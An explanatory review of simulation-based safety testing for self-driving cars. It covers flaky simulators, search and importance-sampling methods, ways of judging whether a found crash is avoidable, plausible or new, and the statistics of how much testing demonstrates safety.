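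Zhong and colleagues point out that simplified simulators, whether two-dimensional or purely numerical, can't test an entire system that takes in raw sensor data. A search in such a simulator could reveal that a planner brakes too late, but it could not have found Apollo's mistake of perceiving two cars side by side as one vehicle.

Companies including Wayve and Waymo have also built learned world models. These are neural networks, trained on recorded drives, that generate what the car's sensors would pick up next. A world model can spare engineers from building each street and vehicle by hand, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the computation each run needs, since a large network has to generate every frame. It can also complicate the search if it produces only images. A conventional simulator stores the exact position of every car, so the time to collision is easy to calculate. With only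 images, another program has to estimate those positions, and its errors feed into the cost function.

### When the same test gives different results

A test is flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same software and scenario. The CARLA simulator, for example, can produce different behaviour across two runs of the same configuration.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several reasons why the same test can give different results, including physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several programs running at once). Concurrency can change the result even if every module is consistent. The perception module might deliver its message a few milliseconds later in one run than in another. The planner then uses an older position for the car in front and brakes one step later, which can turn a near miss into a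 crash. Some driving software also uses random numbers in its calculations.

Estimates of how common flaky tests are differ widely. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) studied the problem in CARLA. According to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), one third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky, with causes including bugs in the simulator and its use of a rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower share for its tool SDC-Scissor, between 1 and 5 per cent, depending on how the researchers defined a failing test. The share evidently depends on the set-up, so testers need to measure it for their own simulator.

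The problem is probably worse for a search than for ordinary tests, because a search that reduces the distance between the cars moves by design towards cases where a slight delay could change the result. A delay might change the result if the cars miss by 10 cm, but it won't if they never come within 20 m of each other.

Random variation can also mislead the search. Suppose a scenario usually ends with a margin of 2 m but ends with 0.5 m in the only run the algorithm evaluates. A genetic algorithm may then breed from it and discard a scenario that usually ends with 1 m. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) investigated how such variation affects automated testing that relies on randomised algorithms. It found that flaky tests were quite common, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving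 Systems Testing* (2025).

Repeating each run helps, but it soon takes a lot of time. Suppose a scenario ends in a crash one time in three. A developer who reruns it once after a repair has a two in three chance of a pass, even if the repair did nothing. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash, she needs 8 runs, which take about an hour and three quarters at 13 minutes each. If the crash happens only one time in twenty, she needs 59 runs, or almost 13 hours. The same uncertainty makes it harder to reduce a failing scenario to its essentials. If the crash disappears when she removes a lorry, the lorry may have caused it, or the car may have avoided the crash by chance.

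The SDC-Scissor dataset excludes flaky tests. Excluding them is reasonable for training a prediction tool but risky for judging safety, because a crash that happens in one run out of twenty may come from a real timing fault in the driving software. *Simulator Ensembles* suggests running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. This at least doubles the number of runs, and engineers have to connect the driving software to a second simulator. Amini and colleagues also studied whether machine learning could identify flaky tests with fewer repeated runs.

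### Splitting a scene into pairs of cars

Considering the ego vehicle with one other car at a time can reduce the number of possibilities. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tried this in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, on a left turn at a T-junction with four other cars on the main road.

Each car's state consists of its position, speed, lane and indicator. With 15 possible positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and an indicator that is on or off, one car has 900 states. Two cars have 900² = 810,000 combined states, which a computer can handle, but five cars have about 6 × 10¹⁴. Splitting the five-car scene into four pairs, each with the ego vehicle and one other car, reduces this to 4 × 810,000 = 3.24 million states.

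For each pair, the algorithm works backward from crashes to calculate v(s), the probability that a run will end in a crash if it continues from state s. This method is called dynamic programming. The value is 1 if the cars have collided and 0 if the run has ended safely. For any other state, it is

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) × v(s′)

where the sum covers every disturbance x, p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance, and s′ is the state it leads to. The algorithm then picks each disturbance with probability

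p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

Suppose the other driver has a 1 per cent chance of suddenly speeding up, and the chance of a crash is 50 per cent if he does and 0.1 per cent if he drives normally. The overall chance of a crash is then v(s) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.006, and the algorithm makes him speed up about 83 per cent of the time. If the values of v were exact, every run from a state where a crash is possible would end in a crash, and more likely crashes would occur more often.

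A neural network combines the four pairs' crash probabilities into one probability for the whole scene. It takes a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the situation, and adds its own estimate for cases the pairs don't capture. It learns the weights from runs with all five cars.

Each of the four cars has seven options at every step. It can brake or accelerate, each at two strengths, switch its indicator, change whether it will turn, or carry on as before. If all four cars choose at once, there are 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations. Corso and colleagues therefore let only one car deviate per step, which leaves 4 × 7 = 28. In the motorway example, the same restriction would reduce 390,625 combinations to 40. Two cars can no longer deviate in the same step, but they can deviate one step apart, which is only 0.18 seconds here.

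The table gives the share of runs in which the ego vehicle crashed. The cross-entropy method, one of the three alternatives, starts with random runs and gradually makes the disturbances that led to dangerous runs more likely.

| Method | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances as rare as in the traffic model | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
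| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% |

With five cars, the new method caused crashes about 200 times as often as ordinary random testing and almost seven times as often as testing with all disturbances equally likely. Its crashes were also far more plausible under the traffic model than those found with equally likely disturbances. In one of its crashes, a car signalled a turn but drove straight, so the ego vehicle pulled out.

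These rates exclude the computing needed beforehand to solve the four pairs and train the network, so the saving in total time is smaller than the factor of 200 suggests. The ego vehicle also followed a few simple rules that depended only on the current traffic. The calculation requires this because v(s) must be the same however the cars reached state s. A system like Apollo stores earlier observations and plans, so two drives with the cars in identical positions may continue differently.

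### Searching in a cheap simulator first

A tester can also do most of the search in a simplified simulator and use a detailed one, which takes more compute, only to adapt the failures found. Copying a failure directly into the detailed simulator often won't reproduce it. For example, if the car brakes slightly earlier there, it may no longer hit a pedestrian who steps out at the same moment.

Koren and colleagues dealt with this using the backward algorithm, which learns from a single example. They first ran adaptive stress testing in the fast simulator until it found a collision. In the slow simulator, the algorithm then started ten steps before the end of that run, where the car and the pedestrian were already close, and learned how to cause a collision from there. Each time it succeeded, it moved the starting point back four steps, until it could cause a collision from the beginning of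 the run.

Starting near the end of the example saves computing time because the early attempts last only a few steps and the algorithm never has to learn the whole sequence at once. The algorithm can also depart from the example, such as by having the pedestrian step out half a second later. If it moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a collision, it rejects the example as an artifact of the low-fidelity simulator.

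Koren and colleagues tested the method on four pairs of simulators. The percentages compare the number of steps the method needed in the more compute-intensive simulator of each pair with the number a direct search needed there.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Expensive steps with the backward algorithm | Expensive steps in a direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 (44.1%) | 44,800 |
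| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 (28.5%) | 46,800 |
| No filter to smooth noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 (41.5%) | 44,800 |
| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) | 135,000 |

In the first three cases, the algorithm could also start with the neural network it had trained in the faster simulator. This further reduced the number of steps in the slower simulator, to 34.0, 6.1 and 6.1 per cent of the number in a direct search. However, this method was less reliable. In other experiments, the algorithm sometimes found a failure only when it started without the trained network.

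The method saves time only if the fast simulator is much faster than the slow one. In the third row, it saved 26,200 slow steps but used 112,000 fast ones, so the total time fell only if a fast step took less than about 23 per cent as long as a slow one. In the fourth row, however, the method needed fewer steps in total, counting both kinds.

The test in DriveSim shows how much time the method might save. After 265,450 steps in the faster simulator, the backward algorithm found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took about ten hours. At that speed, 265,450 steps in DriveSim would have taken about 27 days. But Koren and colleagues did not run a direct search there, so we don't know how many steps it would have needed. The car was also controlled by a short formula, and a full driving system would have made each step slower.

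A search that starts in a simulator that needs little compute may miss failures that occur only in a more compute-intensive one, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Koren and colleagues accept this when the aim is to find a likely and instructive failure, but warn that it could make an estimate of the overall failure rate much too low.

### Predicting results instead of simulating them

The Gaussian process in Bayesian optimisation is one kind of surrogate model, a program that predicts how a new scenario will end. A prediction takes a fraction of a second, so the search can screen thousands of scenarios and simulate only the most promising ones. SDC-Scissor similarly uses machine learning to select which tests to simulate. Lou and colleagues recommend test selection to meet developers' need for faster testing.

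Suppose a tester has 10,000 scenarios, of which 200 lead to a crash. At 3.6 minutes each, simulating them all would take 25 days. A model that correctly flags 80 per cent of the crashes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe scenarios would select 160 crashes and 980 safe scenarios. Simulating those 1,140 would take less than three days. The same number of runs chosen at random would find about 23 crashes.

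The tester first has to simulate enough scenarios to train the model, possibly a lot of them. *Using Causal Inference* notes that much of CARLA's behaviour depends on complex interactions between parameters. For instance, rain might matter only on a bend when the car ahead brakes. The model also misses 40 of the 200 crashes in this example, and these are likely to be the ones that least resemble earlier failures. The tester can reduce this risk by also simulating some scenarios that the model predicts are safe. When the driving software changes, she has to check the predictions against new runs before relying on them again.

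### Disturbing the car only where it behaves unusually

A tester can also use recorded drives to decide where to concentrate the search. In *ReMAV*, Sharif and Marijan (2023) did this for a neural network that drives from camera images in CARLA. They recorded 150 ordinary drives on a straight road, at a pedestrian crossing and at a three-way junction.

They then trained one network to imitate the recorded driving and another to tell the imitation from the original. The second network scores each combination of image and driving command, giving low scores to those that don't look like the car's usual behaviour. Sharif and Marijan interpret a low score as a sign of uncertainty in the car's decisions. During the tests, ReMAV added a small disturbance only when the score fell more than two standard deviations below the average, either by altering the camera image or by changing the action of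 another road user.

For comparison, they also applied the same kinds of disturbance at random moments and at every moment:

| When the disturbances occurred | Share of states disturbed | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Only at low scores (ReMAV) | 9.8% | 34.3% |
| At random moments | 49.8% | 11.0% |
| At every moment | 100% | 11.2% |

ReMAV found about three times as many failures with a fraction of the disturbances, but the last row is puzzling. Constant disturbance also covers every moment when the car's behavior is uncertain, so it should have caused at least as many failures. It may have changed the car's route or speed early on, so that the car reached fewer difficult situations. The drives may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the disturbances, which more repeats would help to rule out.

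Sharif and Marijan also compare ReMAV with the backward algorithm. ReMAV caused its first collision with a pedestrian after 925 simulation steps, while Koren and colleagues reported 4,060 for DriveSim. Sharif and Marijan warn that the frameworks "cannot be equally compared", because they have different goals and ReMAV is meant as a preparatory step for other methods. The simulators and driving software also differed.

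The two step counts also leave out different amounts of preparation. The 4,060 steps include the training in DriveSim but not the 265,450 steps in the low-fidelity simulator. The 925 steps cover only ReMAV's final test, after up to eight hours of preparation. Across all three scenarios, that preparation included 150 recorded drives, 500 training runs and 60 more drives to measure the usual scores. Each could last 2,000 steps, for a total of up to 1.42 million steps in CARLA before ReMAV introduced its first disturbance. Developers who have already recorded ordinary drives in simulation can reuse them, but that saves at most 300,000 steps.

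## What do the results of a search show?

In 2019, Corso and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing (AST) on a simulated crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. The search found 25 failures, all caused by pedestrians. Typically, the front car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. The experiment counted this as a failure because the pedestrian came within half a metre of the car, but no change to the driving software would have prevented it.

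A failure can also be of little use if another driver was to blame, the scene would never occur in real traffic, or the developers already know about it. A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret.

### Could the car have avoided the crash?

Li and colleagues call it a "false rejection" when a test fails a car for not doing something impossible. They criticise methods that create extreme situations without first checking how hard the car can brake and accelerate. The EU's formula includes this check only for cut-ins, but a search can produce many kinds of crash, so it needs a more general rule.

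Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a rough one. They look at the last two seconds before impact. A crash counts as avoidable if, at any moment in that time, the car had at least 5 m of free space beside it or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance in metres is

d = v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where v is the car's speed in m/s, 6.5 m/s² is the assumed braking and 1.5 m is a safety margin. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), the car needs about 57 m.

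Ghazal and colleagues applied the rule to three ways of generating scenarios in CARLA, each with two other cars on a multi-lane highway. PAFOT is a genetic algorithm, and ChatScene uses a language model to turn written descriptions into scenarios. Teach-to-Crash uses two language models, a small one that writes the scenarios and a larger one that gives it advice when the search stalls. The table shows what share of the crashes were avoidable:

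| Method | Ego vehicle at 60 mph | Ego vehicle at 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |

Teach-to-Crash tells its scenario writer to prefer avoidable crashes, yet at 60 mph most of its crashes were unavoidable under the rule. At 48 mph the stopping distance falls to about 37 m, which may explain much of the improvement. PAFOT didn't improve, and Ghazal and colleagues suspect that it sometimes settles on scenarios that put another car right next to the ego vehicle, which would leave little room to avoid a crash at any speed.

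The results also depend on the driving software. The figures in the table are for CARLA's built-in autopilot. When TransFuser drove at the 60 mph setting, 84.1 per cent of the crashes Teach-to-Crash found were avoidable. TransFuser may also have crashed in easier situations, in which case the figure reflects the software as much as the search.

Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the results weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable fault. For example, the rule would count a crash as avoidable if the car had 5 m of free space beside it half a second before impact, even though a car accelerating sideways at 7 m/s² would move less than a metre in that time. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) makes finer distinctions, based on how narrow the escape path is and how quickly the car has to react.

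### Who was to blame?

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they did not respond properly once the situation became dangerous.

For two cars driving in the same direction, the safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v₂²/(2b_max)

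or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The formula assumes the worst. The rear car takes a response time ρ, during which it accelerates at a, and then brakes only at b_min, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², the safe distance is 12.5 + 0.25 + 56.3 − 25 = 44 m. If the other car cuts in 30 m ahead, the ego vehicle has half a second to respond. It must then brake at 6 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. If it does this and the cars still collide, it is not to blame. If it keeps its speed, it is. (RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a collision threatens only when both distances are too small.)

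Corso and colleagues added Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules to the reward used in adaptive stress testing, so that a crash counted as a failure only if the car had responded improperly in more than a chosen share of the time steps. They trained the search with and without this condition on a crossing with one car and one pedestrian, then generated 1,000 runs with each version. In the most common type of crash found without RSS, the car had done nothing wrong. The car had behaved improperly in every crash found with RSS, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these crashes, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, a fault that developers could work on.

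The tester has to choose the numbers in the formula, and they affect who is blamed. In the example above, doubling the response time to one second increases the safe distance from 44 m to 62 m. A car following at 50 m then has a duty to brake that it didn't have before. Corso and colleagues used a response time of zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay, and they advise companies to choose these values carefully.

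RSS keeps crashes in which another driver broke a traffic law first, whereas a simpler filter would discard them all. Real drivers break the law, and a good driver often prevents the crash anyway, so what matters is how the ego vehicle responded, regardless of who created the danger.

Testers can also change how the other cars drive to reduce the number of crashes that are not the driving system's fault. *DynNPC* (2024) generates the behaviour of other vehicles dynamically and looks for violations that the driving system itself causes. It found 20 distinct patterns of violation. In 12 of them the ego vehicle hit another vehicle, in 4 it got stuck, in 3 it crossed a line it should not have, and in 1 it ran a red light.

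### Could the scene occur?

A search that can put objects anywhere could find that the car fails when someone leaves a rubbish bin in the middle of the road. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that looks for failures that could occur on an ordinary street. It rearranges roadside objects such as bins, benches and trees, but only in ways that official and company guidelines allow. For example, a fixed object must stand more than 0.6 m from a road with two or more lanes, and more than 10 m from a single-lane road. Even with these limits, ten permitted places and ten possible objects for each give ten billion layouts.

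The researchers wrote traffic laws as formulas in temporal logic and searched for scenarios in which Apollo would break them. Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws they could test. In most cases, the car hesitated or failed to drive on, but in one scene a group of bins overloaded its perception system, and it misclassified a red light as green.

There were therefore still many failures to find within the limits. However, the guidelines only determine which layouts are allowed, and councils might never build some of them. To judge how often a scene occurs, the tester needs data on real streets or a probability model like the one in AST.

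### Is the failure new?

In the experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues also gave AST a bonus for failures that differed from those it had already found. To compare two failures, they divided each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of matching segments. For instance, if a pedestrian's path in one failure is 2 m to the left of the path in the other all the way across the road, the two paths differ by 2 m.

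| What happened | Standard AST | AST with a bonus for new failures |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian came too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car came too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Both versions ran for the same number of iterations. The number of failures that might point to a fault in the driving software rose from 0 to 10, although most of the failures found were still useless. The bonus rewards different paths, so it also favours two crashes with the same cause if they happen in different places.

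*From Conflicts to Collisions* gets variety differently, with a two-stage search. The first stage looks for scenarios with many different conflicts between vehicles, which are more common than near-collisions. The second takes the scenario with the most conflicts and changes the vehicles involved in them until a collision occurs. Because that scenario contains many conflicts, the second stage has several possible crashes to work towards.

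Counts of "unique" failures depend on how much two scenarios must differ to be counted separately. Ghazal and colleagues describe each scenario by the position and speed of the two other cars at six moments, using eight positions around the ego vehicle and seven speed bands. They count two scenarios as different if any of these entries differ. By this measure, Teach-to-Crash found about 404 distinct failures per search run, or 90 per cent of the scenarios it executed. For PAFOT, the share was about 52 per cent.

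But there are 56¹², or almost 10²¹, possible descriptions, so even minor variations of one crash will often count as different. *AV-FUZZER* reported 59 crashes of only five types. A developer who wants to know how many faults to repair needs a count of types, which takes more work to produce.

### Who sorts the failures?

Automated search saves an engineer from writing thousands of scenarios, but she still has to review the collisions it finds. At 60 mph, ten runs of Teach-to-Crash produced 4,093 collisions. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The avoidability rule would leave about 1,650 collisions, which would still take more than three weeks to review.

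Software can do some of the sorting by applying RSS, removing implausible scenes and grouping crashes with similar paths. Someone still has to choose the response time, write the placement rules and decide how similar two crashes must be to count as one. If the thresholds are too strict, the filter will discard real faults without anyone noticing, so the engineer should check a sample of the rejected cases.

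Finding the cause is harder to automate, and it usually requires information from inside the system. In one crash in *DynNPC*, two vehicles ahead collided and stopped, and the ego vehicle hit them. In the perception output, the boxes drawn around the two stopped vehicles overlapped, which made it hard to estimate the distance to them. A black-box tester, who can't see that output, might conclude that the ego vehicle braked too late. Once developers know the cause, they can also recognise other crashes as duplicates, even if those crashes look quite different from the outside.

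### Would the failure happen on the road?

Some simulated failures are caused by flaws in the simulator, such as a poor model of the tyres, and may disappear in a more detailed simulator or a real car. Checking a scenario on a closed track takes two weeks to a month, according to Lou and colleagues' interviewees. At that rate, checking the 15 faults that Kim and colleagues found in Apollo would take about seven to 15 months.

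Repeating simulated failures on a track can expose the simulator's false alarms, but not the hazards it missed, because those scenarios passed in simulation. To find missed hazards, the tester also has to try some of the scenarios that passed on a real car. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a missed hazard is the more serious error because it can be catastrophic, while a false alarm may be tolerable.

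One proposal is to compare failure rates as well as individual failures. A simulator passes this check if the failure rate estimated from it is close enough to the one estimated from real driving, at a chosen level of confidence.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. A real car has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent), and the simulated car in 45 of 2,000 comparable ones (2.25 per cent). The tester wants to be 95 per cent confident that the estimates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The calculation gives only 83 per cent confidence, so the simulator fails the test. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9 per cent), and the confidence rises to just over 95 per cent.

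This works for near misses because they are common. Crashes are so rare that 500 road scenarios would usually include none, and a bad simulator that also produced none would appear to match the road results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulator can match the real failure rate while failing in very different situations; fixing those simulated failures may do little to improve the real car.

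### What can we conclude if no test fails?

Suppose the car fails in one run out of 1,000. The chance that it passes N independent runs in a row is 0.999ᴺ. For 1,000 runs, this is still 37 per cent, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the failure rate is any lower. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, the tester needs enough runs to push this chance down to 5 per cent:

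N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

She therefore needs 2,995 runs without a failure. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) uses the general form of this formula. At 30 seconds per run, the test takes 25 hours on one simulator. A limit of one failure in a million runs would require about three million runs, which would take nearly three years.

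The survey by Corso and colleagues gives a different bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality. If N runs have produced no failures, the bound on the chance that the failure rate is at least p₀ is

2e^(−2Np₀²)

Setting this to 5 per cent with p₀ = 0.001 gives about 1.84 million runs, over 600 times as many. Both calculations are correct, but Hoeffding's inequality is much looser because it applies to any quantity with fixed limits and doesn't use the fact that test results vary very little when failures are rare. There is no reason to use it for pass/fail tests when none has failed.

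Either way, the runs have to be independent and representative, which means the tester draws each scenario at random, without regard to earlier results, and with the same frequencies as in the traffic the car will meet. A hand-picked suite doesn't meet these conditions. If an engineer writes 3,000 scenarios and none includes low sun, the car may pass them all and still fail whenever the sun is low.

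The collision rate in an automated search doesn't measure how often the car would crash on the road, because the search is designed to find dangerous situations and each run depends on the ones before it. Shimanuki and colleagues' genetic algorithm caused collisions in 18.1 per cent of its runs, compared with 13.8 per cent in their random tests. The random tests don't give a road crash rate either, because they drew speeds and distances evenly from a range, and real drivers don't choose them that way.

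A car that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. For example, it may handle a gap of 16 m but crash when the gap is 20 m, perhaps because it chooses a different manoeuvre. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source autopilots for two properties, which they call rationality and determinacy. An autopilot has rationality if passing the hardest tests means it will also pass the easier ones. It has determinacy if, after completing a manoeuvre from one position, it can also complete it when the test starts from any point along the way. Most of the autopilots did not satisfy these properties.

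Coverage measures can show which regions have had few tests. Corso and colleagues describe one called dispersion, which is the radius of the largest untested region. Another, star discrepancy, compares each region's share of the tests with its share of the space. If a region makes up 10 per cent of the space but receives 40 per cent of the tests, the discrepancy is at least 0.3. Neither measure gives a failure rate, because neither accounts for how often situations occur in traffic, and even a small untested region may contain a common one.

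### How many road miles would be enough?

Driving on public roads gives more representative results, but it takes far longer. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the rule in ISO 21448, an international standard that covers hazards in systems that work as designed. If A is the highest acceptable number of hazardous events per mile, the car must drive

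−ln(α) / A

miles without such an event, where α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the limit is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. The car then has to drive 300 million miles without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need almost 14 years. If the testers decide in advance to allow one fatal crash, the distance rises to about 474 million miles.

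It takes even longer to show that a car is slightly better than human drivers. Suppose it has 5 per cent fewer fatal crashes. Over a distance in which human drivers would have N fatal crashes, the number varies by about √N by chance. The difference of 0.05N is convincing only when it exceeds about 1.645√N, which requires N to be about 1,080. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, that is 108 billion miles.

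Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety (reported in *Exiting the Simulation*).

These calculations also assume that the failure rate stays the same, but Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates can change it. A company that updates its cars every month would never complete 300 million miles with one version. After each update, it would have to show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, or start again. The choice of route also matters, because 300 million miles on dry motorways would provide little evidence about driving in a snowy city.

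### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrects for this in the result. Let p(**x**) be the probability of a scenario in real traffic and q(**x**) its probability in the tests. Each failure counts with the weight p(**x**)/q(**x**), so the estimated failure rate after N runs is

P = (1/N) × (sum of p(**x**)/q(**x**) over all the runs that failed)

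Suppose the driver ahead brakes very hard in one run out of 1,000, and the ego vehicle crashes in 20 per cent of those runs and in no others. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester would expect two crashes on average, but could easily see none or four.

Now she makes the driver brake hard in half of 10,000 runs, and about 1,000 runs end in a crash. Each crash gets the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0002, which is correct. The typical error is about 3 per cent. Ordinary testing would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

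This saving of more than 500 times depends on knowing what causes the crashes. Suppose the car also crashes in one out of every 10,000 runs without hard braking, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then about 0.0003. The tester's 5,000 runs without hard braking will miss these crashes about 61 per cent of the time, leaving her estimate around a third too low. If she sees one, it has a weight of about 2 and doubles her estimate to 0.0004.

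Corso and colleagues treat large weights like this as a warning that the tester has chosen q badly. They describe several remedies, such as limiting the largest weight or combining the result with an estimate from ordinary runs. The tester must also never set q to zero where a failure is possible, so, as Weng and colleagues note, she has to keep running some scenarios that look safe.

In theory, the best choice of q would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they actually occur. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so one run would be enough. The tester can approximate this distribution but can't construct it exactly, because she would first need to know the failure rate. The dynamic programming method for the T-junction approximated the distribution by choosing disturbances according to how likely they were to lead to a crash.

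O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the idea to self-driving cars in 2018, when they proposed rare-event simulation for testing whole driving systems. In 2021, Feng, Yan and colleagues published a test environment that mixes natural and adversarial driving. According to Ghazal and colleagues, its sampling adapts more finely than a fixed grid of positions, but the tester has to train a model first. Later work in *Nature* used a form of reinforcement learning for safety validation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites this line of work, along with a paper that calls the underlying problem the "curse of rarity".

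### The statistical case against scenario-based testing

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical foundation. Companies use it because road testing is slow and expensive, but they have no agreed rule for when to stop testing, and even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown.

To work out that risk, a tester needs the car's failure rate in each logical scenario (θᵢ) and that scenario's share of real traffic (wᵢ). The overall failure rate is the sum of θᵢwᵢ. Suppose a car fails in 1 out of 1,000 cut-ins and 1 out of 100 left turns. If cut-ins make up 80 per cent of its scenarios and left turns the rest, it fails in 0.28 per cent of scenarios overall. With the shares reversed, it fails in 0.82 per cent, almost three times as often, even though the test results are the same.

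Zhao and colleagues also question whether scenario-based testing is always better at making cars safer, because some faults rarely cause failures. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once every 5,000 years of operation. A method that found many such faults would look successful but barely improve safety.

Their model compares two ways of allocating the same number of tests. Suppose a tester has 1,000 tests and 100 logical scenarios, and a single fault affects 10 per cent of the cases in one of those scenarios. She can draw tests at random according to how often they occur on the road, or run ten tests in each logical scenario.

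| Share of real traffic made up by the faulty scenario | Chance of missing the fault with tests drawn as on the road | Chance of missing it with ten tests per logical scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 35% |
| 10% | 0.004% | 35% |

Dividing the tests equally between the two situations is better for finding the fault in the rare one, but choosing tests in proportion to how often each situation occurs on the road is far better for finding the fault in the common one. The fault in the common situation is also more important to find, because it causes 100 times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

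The model is limited by its assumptions that developers repair a fault completely as soon as one test reveals it and that all failures are equally serious. A rare fault that kills a pedestrian may matter more than a common one that makes the car hesitate. The model also divides the tests equally among the scenarios, whereas an automated search would concentrate on the most promising ones. If the fault affects all scenarios alike, the search does better whenever each of its tests is more likely to reveal the fault than a randomly drawn test.

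The proposed remedy also has problems, because nobody knows the exact mix of situations a car will meet, and that mix changes with new roads and roadworks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and don't think testing alone can demonstrate the very low failure rates that self-driving cars need. They suggest using Bayesian statistics to combine test results with other evidence, such as the quality of the development process.

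*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing. The method divides the car's operating conditions into cells, calculates a confidence interval for the success rate in each, and uses importance sampling to add tests where the risk is high. Testing ends when the intervals are narrow enough and the other coverage conditions are met.

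Under the rule, a cell without failures still needs 189 runs if the tester wants each 95 per cent interval to extend no more than 1 percentage point either side of its centre. A thousand such cells need 189,000 runs, which would take about 66 days on one simulator at 30 seconds per run. Even then, the interval for each cell would include failure rates of up to 2 per cent.

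## Which finds more failures in direct comparisons?

Automated testing beat hand-designed scenarios by the widest margin in an experiment by Kuutti and colleagues. Two neural networks each drove behind a car that performed hand-defined manoeuvres for ten simulated hours, and neither crashed. When an adversarial agent drove the car in front, one network crashed 11,227 times and the other 16 times.

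But the agent also had hundreds of times as many hours. In experiments where each method ran a similar number of tests, the differences were smaller, and which method did better depended on whether the researchers counted crashes or kinds of crash.

### Ten hours against eight thousand

One of the two networks learned by imitating examples of driving, and the other by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In the manual tests, the imitation network looked safer because it stayed at least 23.8 m behind the car in front, while the other network came within 7.8 m.

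The adversarial agent reversed that ranking. The table gives the average number of crashes in a training run of 2,500 episodes, each lasting up to five minutes:

| Speed range of the car in front | Imitation network | Reinforcement-learning network |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 487 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315 | 1.2 |
| 12–30 m/s | 800 | 0 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644 | 2 |

A developer who relied on the manual tests would have chosen the network with the more serious weakness, which is a more useful finding than the total number of crashes.

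The totals are weak evidence of which method is more efficient, because the agent had far more driving time. With five training runs for each speed range, it tested each network for up to 4,167 hours, over 400 times as long as the manual tests. In the range of 17 to 30 m/s, for which both networks had been trained, the agent took an average of 563 episodes, or 47 hours of driving, to cause its first crash with the imitation network. Even in the range where it succeeded soonest, it needed 245 episodes, or about 20 hours. If the researchers had stopped the agent after ten hours, it would probably have found no crashes either.

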